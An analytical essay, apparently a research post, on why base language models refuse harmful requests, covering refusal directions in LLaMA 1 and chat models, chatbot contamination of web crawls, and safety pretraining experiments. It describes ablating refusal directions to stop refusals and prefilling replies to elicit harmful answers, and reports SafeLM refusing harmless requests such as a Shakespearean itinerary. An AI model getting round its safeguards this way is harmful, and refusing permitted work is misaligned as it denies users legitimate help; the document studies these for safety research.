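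Greedy decoding can turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in refusals. In the earlier example, "Sorry" had a probability of 0.15 and "You" a probability of 0.10. Suppose these figures are for harmful requests, and that for harmless ones "Sorry" drops to 0.09 while "You" stays at 0.10 or slightly above. The model would refuse every harmful request and no harmless one, even though harm multiplied the odds of starting with "Sorry" by only about 1.8. A 30-fold difference in counted refusals therefore does not measure how strongly harm affects the model's probabilities. It does show that harm has some effect, which is enough to rule out a habit that ignores what the request is about.

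### If people on the web refuse selectively

The web-phrasing explanation could account for selective refusals, because people on the web also refuse selectively. Members of a legal forum may refuse to help someone hide money from a former spouse, and a pharmacist answering questions online may refuse to explain how to get a drug without a prescription. If refusals in the training text follow harmful requests more often than harmless ones, a model that imitates the text will reproduce that pattern.

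This reply may well be correct. It also changes the hypothesis considerably, as an invented corpus shows. Suppose that the corpus contains 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that people declined at the same rates as the three base models:

| | Declined | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 345 | 9,655 | 10,000 |

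People declined 3.45% of all the requests. A model that had learned only this overall figure would give refusal a probability of 3.45% whether the request was harmful or harmless. To give refusal a probability of 48% after a harmful request, a model has to learn the figure in the first row.

That figure depends very little on how common refusals are overall. The rate for harmful requests would still be 48% if people had declined only ten harmless requests, which would make refusals about six times rarer in the corpus, or if they had declined 2,000 more than they did, which would make refusals nearly seven times as common. So a refusal phrase could be rare on the internet and still be a base model's usual reply to a harmful request, or it could be extremely common and almost never follow one. The explanation works only if refusals are common after harmful requests.

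Researchers could check this claim about conditional frequencies. The odds of being harmful are 48 to 297, or 0.16, for declined requests and 52 to 9,603, or 0.0054, for answered ones, so they are again about 30 times as high for declined requests. This factor does not depend on how many harmful requests the corpus contains, since doubling the first row of the table would leave it unchanged. If a base model reproduces the frequencies of its training text, the odds of being harmful should also be about 30 times as high for requests that people on the web declined as for those they answered. Greedy decoding could produce the same refusal rates from a smaller factor, as the example with "Sorry" showed, so a smaller factor in the corpus would not refute the explanation unless it was near 1.

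In this form, the hypothesis comes close to saying that the model has learned a rule. To reproduce a frequency that depends on harm, a model must detect harm, or something that usually accompanies it, and adjust its reply. It can't look up the frequency for most of the requests in a test such as JailbreakBench, because few of them are likely to occur word for word in the training text. Its reply to a new request therefore depends on which requests in the training text it treats as similar. If it groups requests by harm, it refuses harmful requests as a class, which was the first condition for a learned policy of refusal.

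A model might instead group requests by difficulty, which is the most likely alternative because the sentence Conmy quotes ends with "I don't know how to". Suppose that 80% of the harmful requests in a test are difficult, such as requests for synthesis routes or working malware, but only 5% of the harmless ones are. If a model refuses 60% of difficult requests and no easy ones, regardless of harm, it will refuse 48% of the harmful requests (0.80 × 0.60) and 3% of the harmless ones (0.05 × 0.60). These match the rates in the 2024 experiment, so a model could produce those rates without any sensitivity to harm.

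The shares of difficult requests are made up, but a gap between them is plausible because most Alpaca tasks are easy. The harmless requests in XSTest can't show whether a model refuses out of ignorance or because it recognises harm. For example, a question about killing a Python process sounds alarming but is easy to answer, so both kinds of model would answer it.

Researchers would need to vary harm and difficulty independently to separate the two explanations, and none of the refusal rates in the table of factors comes from such a test. The test would include harmful but easy requests, such as writing a letter that insults a colleague, and harmless but difficult ones, such as proving an obscure theorem. If base models have picked up a habit of pleading ignorance from the web, they should write the letter and decline the proof, but if they refuse because a request is harmful, they should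 decline the letter and attempt the proof, even if they do it badly.

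## Refusals that plead inability in the first LLaMA model

The main evidence that some base models refuse out of ignorance comes from LLaMA 1 7B. *Base LLMs refuse too* uses the term "incompetent refusal" for refusing a request by claiming not to understand it or to be unable to do it. In a safety refusal, the model declines because the request is harmful or wrong.

### Training text from before ChatGPT

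Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, so its release date leaves open whether the model learned from ChatGPT's replies. But at least 82% of its training text is older than ChatGPT by almost two years or more. Meta took 67% of the text from five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, and another 15% from C4, which *Dated Data* (2024) traces to a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. The rest includes books and code from GitHub, which Kissane and colleagues think are unlikely to contain refusals in ChatGPT's style.

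These dates don't rule out text from older software. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had been producing apologetic error messages for years, and some of those messages probably reached the web. Most were about things the software couldn't do, so a model could have learned from them to plead inability more easily than to refuse on safety grounds.

### What the experiment found

LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, usually with a short, blunt statement. Its chat version, Vicuna 7B v1.1, gave long, moralistic explanations. This contrast is an impression from reading the replies, not a count.

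Kissane and colleagues then computed one refusal direction from LLaMA's activations and another from Vicuna's. Each was the difference between the average activations for 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They tried both adding these directions to the models' activations and removing them while the models generated text.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add LLaMA's direction to LLaMA | More refusals of harmful and harmless requests, often pleading inability |
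| Add Vicuna's direction to LLaMA | More refusals of both, in a different style |
| Remove the refusal direction from LLaMA | Little change in the refusal rate |
| Remove Vicuna's direction from Vicuna | Refusals largely stop |
| Remove LLaMA's direction from Vicuna | Refusals continue |

Adding the direction caused LLaMA to refuse, but the model's ordinary refusals did not depend on it, since they continued when it was removed. This could happen if a model had two separate routes to a refusal, for example one for harm and one for lacking an answer. Strengthening either route would produce refusals, but blocking one would leave the other open.

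Kissane and colleagues suggest that no single direction controls refusal in LLaMA, and that the model may have a separate direction for incompetent refusals, which would take different data or a different method to find. Removing LLaMA's refusal direction did not stop Vicuna's refusals, which suggests that chat training gave Vicuna a way of refusing that LLaMA lacked.

The pleas of inability are harder to interpret than the table suggests. The post describes them in replies that the researchers had altered by adding LLaMA's direction. Conmy's comment says that LLaMA often gives incompetent refusals, but neither the comment nor the post says how many of its unaltered refusals pleaded inability. The automatic count doesn't distinguish "I'm sorry, I don't understand" from "I'm sorry, that would be wrong", so it can't be used to find the number.

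LLaMA's claims of inability in response to harmless requests were also mostly false, in the sense that it rarely refused such requests when its activations were unaltered. The three base models refused 3% of harmless requests on average. Even if Qwen and Gemma refused none, LLaMA's rate would have been at most 9%, or just over 10% allowing for rounding. So adding the direction made the model say it didn't understand requests that it would normally have tried to answer, or at least would not have refused.

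The direction may have carried a signal that LLaMA normally produces when a request confuses it. Alternatively, adding any large vector may disrupt the model's processing enough to make a confused reply likely. Adding a random vector of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but Kissane and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Three readings of the pleas

LLaMA may be repeating a common sentence from the web, as Conmy guesses. This is slightly less likely because Meta removed duplicate lines from the 67% of the text that came directly from Common Crawl. That would have removed most copies of a stock apology on its own line, but not copies inside longer lines.

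On another reading, LLaMA's activations encode that it has no answer, and this leads to the plea of inability. The wording might still come from the web, but the model would use it when it lacked the relevant knowledge. The two readings predict different replies to a request the model can answer. Researchers could take each unaltered plea, supply the opening words of an answer, and let the model continue. If it often gave a good answer, the plea would be a poor guide to what the model can answer.

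LLaMA 1 7B may be too weak for the content of its replies to mean much. Kissane and colleagues note that its replies often seem "a bit dumb" and that it sometimes just repeats the instruction. They warn that LLaMA may differ from Qwen and Gemma because it is less capable, rather than because its training data lacked ChatGPT text. Newer pretraining methods could also explain the difference.

LLaMA's weakness as a model could explain the clumsy wording of its refusals, and perhaps why removing one direction didn't stop them. It can explain why LLaMA refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones only if the harmful requests were also harder.

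### How models register that they lack an answer

There is good evidence that a base model can detect when it lacks knowledge, at least about names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

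To find what distinguished the two groups internally, they used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler components, few of which are active at once. In the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The same components distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of name. One of the components for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

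The researchers tested the effect on refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. When they strengthened the component for unknown names, it declined almost all of them. When they stopped the model from using that component's direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the component for known names could instead make the model invent an answer, as it did about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

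This evidence supports only half of the second reading of LLaMA's claims of inability. The signal for an unknown name exists before chat training, but Ferrando and colleagues used only a chat-trained model to test whether the signal causes refusals, and that model's developers had explicitly trained it to decline when it lacked an answer. The base models in their experiment were completing statements, where a guess is the natural continuation. A base model might therefore have the signal and still guess.

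Anthropic describes a different mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary of the work, reports that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something suppresses this default. The full account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces the internal steps that lead the model to answer or decline. It describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and links some invented answers to misfires of those circuits.

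If LLaMA worked this way, it could refuse a strange request without any signal for harm. It would decline by default unless something in the request was familiar enough to suppress that default. But Claude's default may well come from chat training, and a study of Claude can't show that LLaMA has one too.

### How pleas of ignorance relate to safety refusals

If knowledge-based and safety-based refusals partly share a mechanism, a direction computed from harmful requests could make a model plead ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), using three chat models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it) and versions of them with extra refusal training.

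The researchers built 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request was unanswerable because it concerned something fictional or otherwise unsupported, and another was inappropriate because it involved a real, sensitive target or action. The other two were close copies, edited so that the models should answer them. For example, several requests could ask for a phone number but differ in whose it was. They kept only the sets in which all six models refused the first two requests and answered the other two.

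For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by subtracting the activations for the answerable copies. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the directions agreed most, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, so the two kinds of refusal shared much of their signal.

A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations was right for 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, where guessing would get 50%, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right for only 58% to 63% of the safety cases. The differences were clearest in the last layers, where the direction common to both kinds of refusal was associated with words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son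 and colleagues conclude that the models first commit to refusing and then specify the reason.

Some of the overlap may come from the requests. A chat model asked for a private person's phone number probably doesn't know the number, so a request meant to test safety can also test knowledge. The extra training can't be the whole cause, because the three original chat models showed the same overlap. But those models had already been trained for chat, which may have taught them to open both kinds of refusal the same way.

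Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared kinds of refusal in three chat models (gemma-2-9b-it, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat). They computed 11 directions from different sets of requests, including harmful ones, incomplete ones and ones the model can't fulfill. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones, but the reason they gave varied with the direction.

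The direction derived from incomplete requests most closely matches LLaMA's pleas of inability. One example reply begins, "I can't understand what you're saying; I'm not sure what you mean." The prompt was either a question about how to steal money from an old lady or "Why did you hit me?", neither of which is hard to understand. When this direction was added on harmful requests that the models already refused, 76% of Gemma's replies and 60% of Llama's were claims of not understanding, while 60% of Qwen's were no longer refusals. The main direction derived from harmful requests produced objections about safety or ethics in 80% of Llama's replies and all of Gemma's and Qwen's.

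LLaMA 1 7B falsely claimed to be unable to fulfill harmless requests when researchers added a direction computed from harmful ones. In these chat models, a direction computed from incomplete requests had a more similar effect than one computed from harmful requests. This makes it more plausible that LLaMA's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests partly because the harmful ones confused it. The comparison is loose because a safety objection would have been an odd reply to the harmless requests LLaMA was given.

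The experiments on removing directions may also explain why LLaMA kept refusing. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. Their results in a shared pool of refused prompts fit this account poorly, because removing the main safety direction ended at most 14.1% of the refusals there. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets of requests ended 69.5% to 87.1% of them. Testing a mixed direction on LLaMA would be a good way to follow up the suggestion that it needs different data. Joad and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to base models.

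### Separating harm from difficulty

Harmful requests are often harder than the harmless ones used for comparison, which can distort the result even if a model does respond to harm. In an invented example, a model refuses at these rates:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.8% | 26.9% |
| Harmful | 11.9% | 73.1% |

This model's odds of refusing are about 7 times as high when a request is harmful, whether it is easy or hard, and about 20 times as high when it is hard. If 60% of the harmful requests in a test are hard, but only 5% of the harmless ones are, the model will refuse about 49% of the harmful requests (0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 11.9%) and about 3% of the harmless ones (0.05 × 26.9% + 0.95 × 1.8%).

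These rates nearly match the averages in the 2024 experiment. The odds of refusing are about 30 times as high for the harmful requests, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would overstate the effect of harm fourfold.

A proper control would fill in all four cells of the table for a real base model. The hard but harmless requests matter most for refusals that plead inability. They would have to be hard for the model being tested rather than for people, because LLaMA 1 7B may fail at tasks that most people find easy. Researchers could measure difficulty as Ferrando and colleagues did, by checking which questions the model gets right when it has to answer.

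Difficulty is harder to measure for harmful requests, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. One solution is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one that requires much the same knowledge. For instance, a request for a forged letter from a bank could be paired with a request for an ordinary business letter. Researchers would then estimate the model's ability from its performance on the harmless request, and compare refusal rates within each pair.

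Kissane and colleagues report no control for difficulty on their base models. Son and colleagues come closest to one, with matched requests that include harmless but unanswerable ones, but they tested only chat models. They also discarded every set in which a model failed to refuse as intended, so their results can't show how often ignorance leads to refusal.

Researchers could easily run a first test on LLaMA 1 7B by putting questions about known and unknown basketball players into the template from the 2024 experiment, without changing the model's activations. If LLaMA responded that it didn't know about Wilson Brown, an unknown player, but answered about LeBron James, missing knowledge would be causing it to refuse harmless requests. If it made up a birth date for Brown, as base models often do, ignorance would be a less likely cause of its other refusals.

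JailbreakBench includes requests for malware, which a weak model would struggle to write, and for defamatory articles, which need little special knowledge. Sorting LLaMA's 100 existing replies by the difficulty of the request would show whether it refused the articles as often as the malware, and reading the refusals would show which ones mention harm.

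## The view that chatbot text and curated data explain the refusals

Most of the base models that people have tested for refusal are newer than LLaMA 1 7B, and their developers did not train them on plain web text. If the training text already shows an assistant declining harmful requests, a base model may refuse simply because it imitates those examples. Refusals can enter a corpus, or gain weight in it, by four routes:

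- Copied replies. People post ChatGPT's replies on web pages, and developers collect those pages along with everything else.
- Synthetic text. Developers have chat models write or rewrite training text, and some of those models' habits come with it.
- Instruction data. Developers mix requests and good answers into pretraining, and some of the answers may decline.
- Filters. Developers remove harmful text. This adds no refusals, but it takes away examples of people complying, so refusals make up a larger share of the replies that remain.

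Copied chatbot replies get into a corpus without anyone deciding to include them. Developers choose their own synthetic text, instruction data and filters, so these could explain why base models of similar age refuse at such different rates.

### Chatbot phrases in web crawls

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, made a rough measurement of chatbot contamination over time in *FineWeb*, its account of building a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The corpus consists of Common Crawl pages from 2013 to 2024, according to the accompanying paper, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The researchers knew of no foolproof way to detect text written by a language model, so they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "rich tapestry", "delve", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these expressions stayed roughly level until a crawl from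 spring 2023, then rose steeply. The timing fits ChatGPT's release a few months earlier.

None of the seven expressions is a refusal, though "As a large language model" often introduces one. Words like "delve" probably reach the web mainly through articles that people wrote with ChatGPT's help, and those people usually received an answer rather than a refusal. Refusals get online in other ways, such as when a user complains about one or pastes one into a product description without reading it. The amount of chatbot text on the web could therefore grow a great deal while the number of refusals grew much less.

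To find out why some crawls produced better models than others, Hugging Face trained two 1.8-billion-weight models on text from each crawl, 192 models in all, and compared them on standard benchmarks. If someone gave these models harmful requests, and those trained on crawls from spring 2023 onwards refused more often, that would be good evidence that the refusals come from copied chatbot replies, because little except the date of the web text differs between the models. But each model was trained on only 27 billion tokens and might be too weak to answer or refuse coherently.

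### What developers add to the text

According to the report on Qwen2, a 2024 family of models from Alibaba, the developers used Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and to write new pretraining text. They also mixed in "high-quality multi-task instruction data", as they had for previous Qwen models. Those presumably include Qwen 1.5, whose smallest base model was one of the three in the 2024 experiment. Training on instruction data would explain why that model worked with the unchanged template of its chat version. It would explain the refusals only if some of the instructions were harmful and the answers declined them, which the report does not specify.

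Other developers also use language models to write or select training data. Microsoft trained Phi-3 on heavily filtered web text and text written by language models, according to its developers, quoted by Hugging Face. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected good training text for Llama 3.

Olmo 3 allows a much closer look. About 76% of its pretraining text comes from web crawls that run to the end of December 2024, some 20 months after phrases typical of ChatGPT began to spread. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept chats and question-answer pairs out of this first stage. But chats still influenced which web pages the model learned from, because the developers trained a classifier to score page quality, and its examples of good text included chatbot conversations. They then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. The classifier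 would probably give a high score to a page containing a copied ChatGPT reply, so the model could train on that reply several times.

Deleting duplicates would not have removed many stock apologies. The developers deleted pages that were copies or near-copies of others, as well as repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 500 characters of English). A stock apology is less than a tenth of that length, so it could remain on any number of otherwise different pages.

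Midtraining, the second stage, uses far more text from language models than the first. Of its roughly 100 billion tokens, about 57.5 billion come from sources that the developers label synthetic, mostly mathematics, code and questions about given passages. Instruction data accounts for 6.1 billion tokens, of which 5 billion come from Flan, a collection of older language tasks phrased as instructions. Flan is unlikely to contain many refusals.

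The other 1.1 billion come from Tulu 3, the Allen Institute's own data for training chat models, and are a much more likely source. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that Tulu 3 includes two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Ettinger and colleagues describe only light processing of the Tulu data for midtraining, and they restored examples that they had dropped from the final Tulu 3 release. If their sample included the safety datasets, the Olmo 3 base model was trained directly to refuse harmful requests.

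The Tulu data make up only about 0.02% of all the text from the two stages, but they come near the end and in a distinctive format, with two line breaks between messages. This format may be why the Olmo 3 base model refused so selectively when Wang and colleagues started its reply with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". To the model, that sequence resembles the point where a request ends and an answer begins.

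Other developers now use the same data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different base model whose midtraining variants all use the Olmo 3 mixture too, with changes only to some science and reasoning sources. If both models turned out to refuse harmful requests, they would not be independent evidence that pretraining produces refusals, since both could have learned to refuse from the same Tulu examples.

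### How a small amount of chatbot text could matter

Chatbot text can be the main influence on how a model continues a prompt template, even if it is rare in the corpus, because the template looks much more like a chatbot transcript than like ordinary web text.

Suppose that a corpus contains a million harmful requests that people put to other people, who declined 5% of them. It also contains 10,000 harmful requests to chatbots, which declined 95%. Over the whole corpus, the refusal rate is only 5.9%. Now suppose that the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" appear around one in 1,000 of the human exchanges and one in five of the chatbot exchanges:

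| | With the labels | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Human exchanges | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chatbot exchanges | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,950 |

A model that has learned these frequencies will give refusal a probability of 65% when the labels appear, although chatbots supplied only 1% of the exchanges. The web-phrasing explanation also needs this conditional frequency, and here it would clearly come from the chatbot exchanges. Chatbots refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so a model that imitates them will do the same.

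The example also implies that the refusal rate should fall towards the human rate of 5% when the template looks nothing like a chatbot transcript. Llama-3.1-8B provides a little evidence against this, since it refused about as many AdvBench requests after "Q:" and "A:" as after "User:" and "Assistant:". But the two tests differed in other ways, and chatbot transcripts on the web may well use "Q:" and "A:" too.

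### Chan's argument from filtering

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too* that there were good reasons to expect Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 to refuse, since neither was trained on unfiltered web text. For Qwen, he cited the synthetic text and instruction data used to train its successor. He thought Gemma 2's training data had no synthetic text from larger models, so he cited Google's report that it filtered the pretraining text to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". According to the report, this should make both the base and fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content. Chan guessed that filtering explained Gemma's refusals better than contamination from ChatGPT text did.

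Simple numbers show how this could work. Suppose that people in the raw text received 100 harmful requests, declined 20 and answered 80. A filter removes 75 of the answers because they contain dangerous instructions, but only two of the refusals. The corpus now has 18 refusals and five answers, so the refusal rate after a harmful request has risen from 20% to 78% without anyone adding a refusal. In general,

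odds of refusal after filtering = odds before × (share of refusals kept ÷ share of answers kept).

Here that is 0.25 × (0.90 ÷ 0.0625), or 3.6, which is the same as 18 to five.

The effect depends on the filter removing refusals and answers at different rates. Many filters score a whole page, and a page containing a harmful request may be classed as harmful whatever the reply. If the filter removed 90% of both the refusals and the answers, the odds would stay at 0.25, and the model would have fewer examples to learn from.

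Chan soon stopped offering this argument as the main explanation, because LLaMA 1 refuses too. He had already admitted that he did not understand that model's behaviour. He came to see its refusals as a strong sign of a training data artefact, though presumably not one that depended on the curation he had described for Qwen and Gemma.

His withdrawal was reasonable. LLaMA 1 shows that a base model can refuse without curated data, but different models can refuse for different reasons, so such data may still have affected the other two. Part of LLaMA's text came from C4, which had gone through a simple filter. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that such filters, against certain sites or explicit profanity, are common in pretraining. But a profanity filter removes very little text and could hardly account for a refusal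 rate of about one half.

LLaMA 1's refusal rate is a better argument for Chan's change of mind. It was close to the average of the three models, so training Qwen and Gemma on more curated text had no obvious effect on how often they refused. The main difference was that their refusals were more fluent. Chan therefore kept a weaker claim, that filtered, synthetic and instruction data, along with ChatGPT contamination, may be a large part of why modern base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently.

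This seems likely, although the evidence is a comparison of three models, one of which was also the least capable. Curation may have affected later models more, since some recent Qwen base models refuse more than 90% of blunt harmful requests. Filtering alone explains this poorly. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 both filter harmful content from their pretraining text, yet Qwen3-8B-Base refused about five times as many AdvBench requests as Llama-3.1-8B. Unless Qwen's filter is far stricter, something else must account for most of the gap, and instruction data that contains refusals is an obvious candidate.

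### Adding refusals to pretraining

Experiments that change the pretraining text but keep the model the same are better evidence than comparisons between different developers' models. *Safety Pretraining* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind, on models with 1.7 billion weights.

To build a dataset called RefuseWeb, the researchers had classifiers score web texts for harm from 0 to 5 and used those that scored 4 or 5 as source material. A language model turned each text into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful, such as malware or help with fraud. The assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user, declines, briefly explains the harm and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The researchers then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so the training data would show many kinds of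 speakers refusing.

A second dataset, Moral Education, contains articles rather than dialogues. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, rewrote the RefuseWeb conversations as educational web articles that explain why the behaviour is wrong. A language model also rewrote texts with scores from 1 to 3, keeping the information but adding context about the risks.

The researchers tested the models at three points. Directly after pretraining, an ordinary base model completed 44% of a set of unfinished harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After chat training that included refusals, all the models rarely complied with harmful requests, so the difference had almost vanished. It reappeared after the researchers trained the chat models further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing about safety but tend to erode a model's refusals. The following rates are from this last point:

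| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| The same, plus RefuseWeb | 25.1% |
| The same, plus RefuseWeb and Moral Education | 20.0% |

Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, and then adding the moral education articles lowered it by another 5.1. *Safety Pretraining* describes moral education as the largest gain, but the refusals had a larger effect in its own figures. The order in which the data was added could affect this comparison, because the researchers never added the articles without the refusals.

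These figures show that refusals in pretraining text can still affect a model's behaviour after two later stages of training, but they do not measure how often the base model refused. The test on the base models is more relevant, but it compares the ordinary corpus with all the changes together, so the rewritten texts could explain as much of the lower rate of harmful completions as RefuseWeb does. A refusal is also an unnatural way to continue an unfinished prompt. A base model given the first half of a sentence about building a weapon will usually finish the sentence, and the safest ending may be something harmless instead of an apology.

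The "ordinary" model's training corpus also contained chatbot text, in the form of Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing by a language model. Another part of the corpus, FineWeb-Edu, is the educational portion of FineWeb. To select it, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 500,000 sample pages, and a smaller classifier then removed 92% of the dataset. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding deliberate refusals to a corpus that already contains synthetic text, and some of the ordinary model's behaviour may come from that text.

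The result for texts with a score of 0 bears on Chan's original argument. If removing harmful text were enough to make a model refuse, the model trained on these texts should have answered fewer harmful requests than the one trained on the original corpus, but it answered five points more. *Safety Pretraining* suggests that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. However, the comparison comes after chat training and mathematics training, so it may show only that filtering makes later safety training less durable.

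*Beyond Safe Data* found a related problem in an invented medical world, where the researchers controlled every fact. Some training sentences went from a drug to its effect, and others went from an effect to a drug that causes it. The researchers removed every sentence that went from a harmful effect to a drug, which left no direct instructions for hurting anyone. After chat training, the model refused direct requests for such a drug. But when the researchers started its reply with a harmless-looking word or a "safe" tag, it named a correct drug in up to 30.6% of cases, apparently by reversing facts like "drug B leads to heart failure". Removing examples of compliance therefore does not remove the ability to comply, so if a filter makes a base model refuse, it must do so by changing which reply is more probable.

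### The amount and timing of the added text

If refusals in the training text directly determined how often a model refuses, more of them should make a model safer. Sam and colleagues partly tested this with the *Safety Pretraining* data. They trained each 1.7-billion-weight model on 600 billion tokens, starting with web text that a classifier had rated safe. They added the refusals and rewritten texts at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

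When each token was sampled from the ten most probable, the base model that never received the new texts completed more harmful prompts than the others. The safest base models first received those texts after 20% or 60% of training, rather than from the start. A model trained on the new mixture for only its last 240 billion tokens therefore did better than one trained on it for all 600 billion.

Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn much from safety data. Their result matters for the curated-data explanation because it means that a developer can change a base model's behaviour late in pretraining, and midtraining mixtures such as Olmo 3's come even later. But the treated text in this experiment made up a much larger part of the corpus than the Tulu data did in Olmo 3, and it included rewritten articles as well as refusals. The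 experiment therefore cannot show that 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data would be enough.

Strict filtering did poorly in this experiment too. The model trained only on safe text, with nothing added, was the least safe of the four under this method of picking tokens. Sam and colleagues show that adding refusals and explanations works better than filtering, but they can't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing because they didn't include a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

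### Stopping instead of refusing

*Beyond Safe Data* changes the pretraining text in another way, by adding safety labels. The researchers divided web pages into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the type of harm if unsafe. They inserted the label after the segment. After an "Unsafe" label, they also inserted the end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there.

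With no chat training, a base model trained on unchanged pages gave harmful completions to 9.89% of unfinished prompts. The model trained on pages with verdicts did so for 2.92%, a reduction of about 70%. A third version, whose inserted text also included a short hint connecting one segment to the next, did so for 1.01%, about 90% less than the first model.

The models had learned to write a verdict and stop, so the rate could have dropped to 1.01% without them refusing a single request. The results are evidence that a model can learn from pretraining text to notice harm in what it has just written, which is useful for refusing requests but is a separate ability.

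The prompts come from *Safety Pretraining*, but the untreated models in the two papers differed on them by 34 points. That gap is slightly larger than the effect of safety pretraining, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

*Beyond Safe Data* later shows that habits from pretraining do not always last. When pretraining with inserted verdicts was followed by ordinary chat training without them, the benefit largely disappeared. In tests where the reply to a harmful request already began with the start of a harmful answer, this model failed to refuse 91.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a model that had never seen a verdict and 10.9% for a model trained with verdicts in both stages. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, the added text still made a difference after ordinary chat training, possibly because refusal dialogues resemble the data in chat training, whereas inserted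 verdicts do not.

### A refusal to write in Shakespearean style

*Beyond Safe Data* also tested the chat version of SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, and found that it sometimes refused harmless requests. One user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. SafeLM declined on the grounds that the style was not culturally appropriate for a trip to Japan. It also refused to write an advertisement for a comfortable diaper, on the grounds that it would not help promote products, especially ones for children.

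Both replies have the structure of a RefuseWeb refusal, with a polite apology, a reason and an alternative, but the reasons make no sense. SafeLM had evidently learned how to explain a refusal better than when to refuse, so a reason in a refusal is not good evidence that a model has recognised any harm.

On 300 everyday requests, the judge rated 266 of SafeLM's replies as helpful, against 281 for a model with ordinary pretraining. The two models also had different chat training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text. Two other results make pretraining a less likely cause of the lower score. *Safety Pretraining* found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects, and Sam and colleagues found that models which received the refusals and rewritten texts early were slightly more willing to follow everyday instructions. SafeLM's chat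 training included WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which could have taught a small model to refuse too much.

### Removing the suspected text

Experiments that add refusals to a corpus make it plausible that such text is sufficient to produce a refusing base model. This is an inference, because the base-model figures in *Safety Pretraining*, *Beyond Safe Data* and the work of Sam and colleagues all count harmful completions rather than refusals. Even if such text is sufficient, it may not be why a model trained on another corpus refuses. LLaMA 1 refused requests with little filtering of this kind, and Gemma 2 might have refused just as often if Google had filtered nothing.

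Text about AI may also affect a model even if it contains no refusals to copy. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues increased the share of pretraining text that portrays AI systems as well-behaved. They found that the resulting models took far fewer misaligned actions. But this experiment also added text, and removing text about AI would test more directly whether it causes existing models' refusals.

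Olmo 3 is well suited to this because its data are public and its developers already have a method that takes little compute. To judge a new dataset, Ettinger and colleagues continue training one model on five billion tokens of it mixed with five billion tokens of web text, and another on ten billion tokens of web text alone. They compare the two models on abilities such as mathematics, but the same comparison could show how much the Tulu data raise the refusal rate. Training a third model on the Tulu data without the refusals would show whether the refusals themselves were responsible or whether any set of requests and answers would have the same effect.

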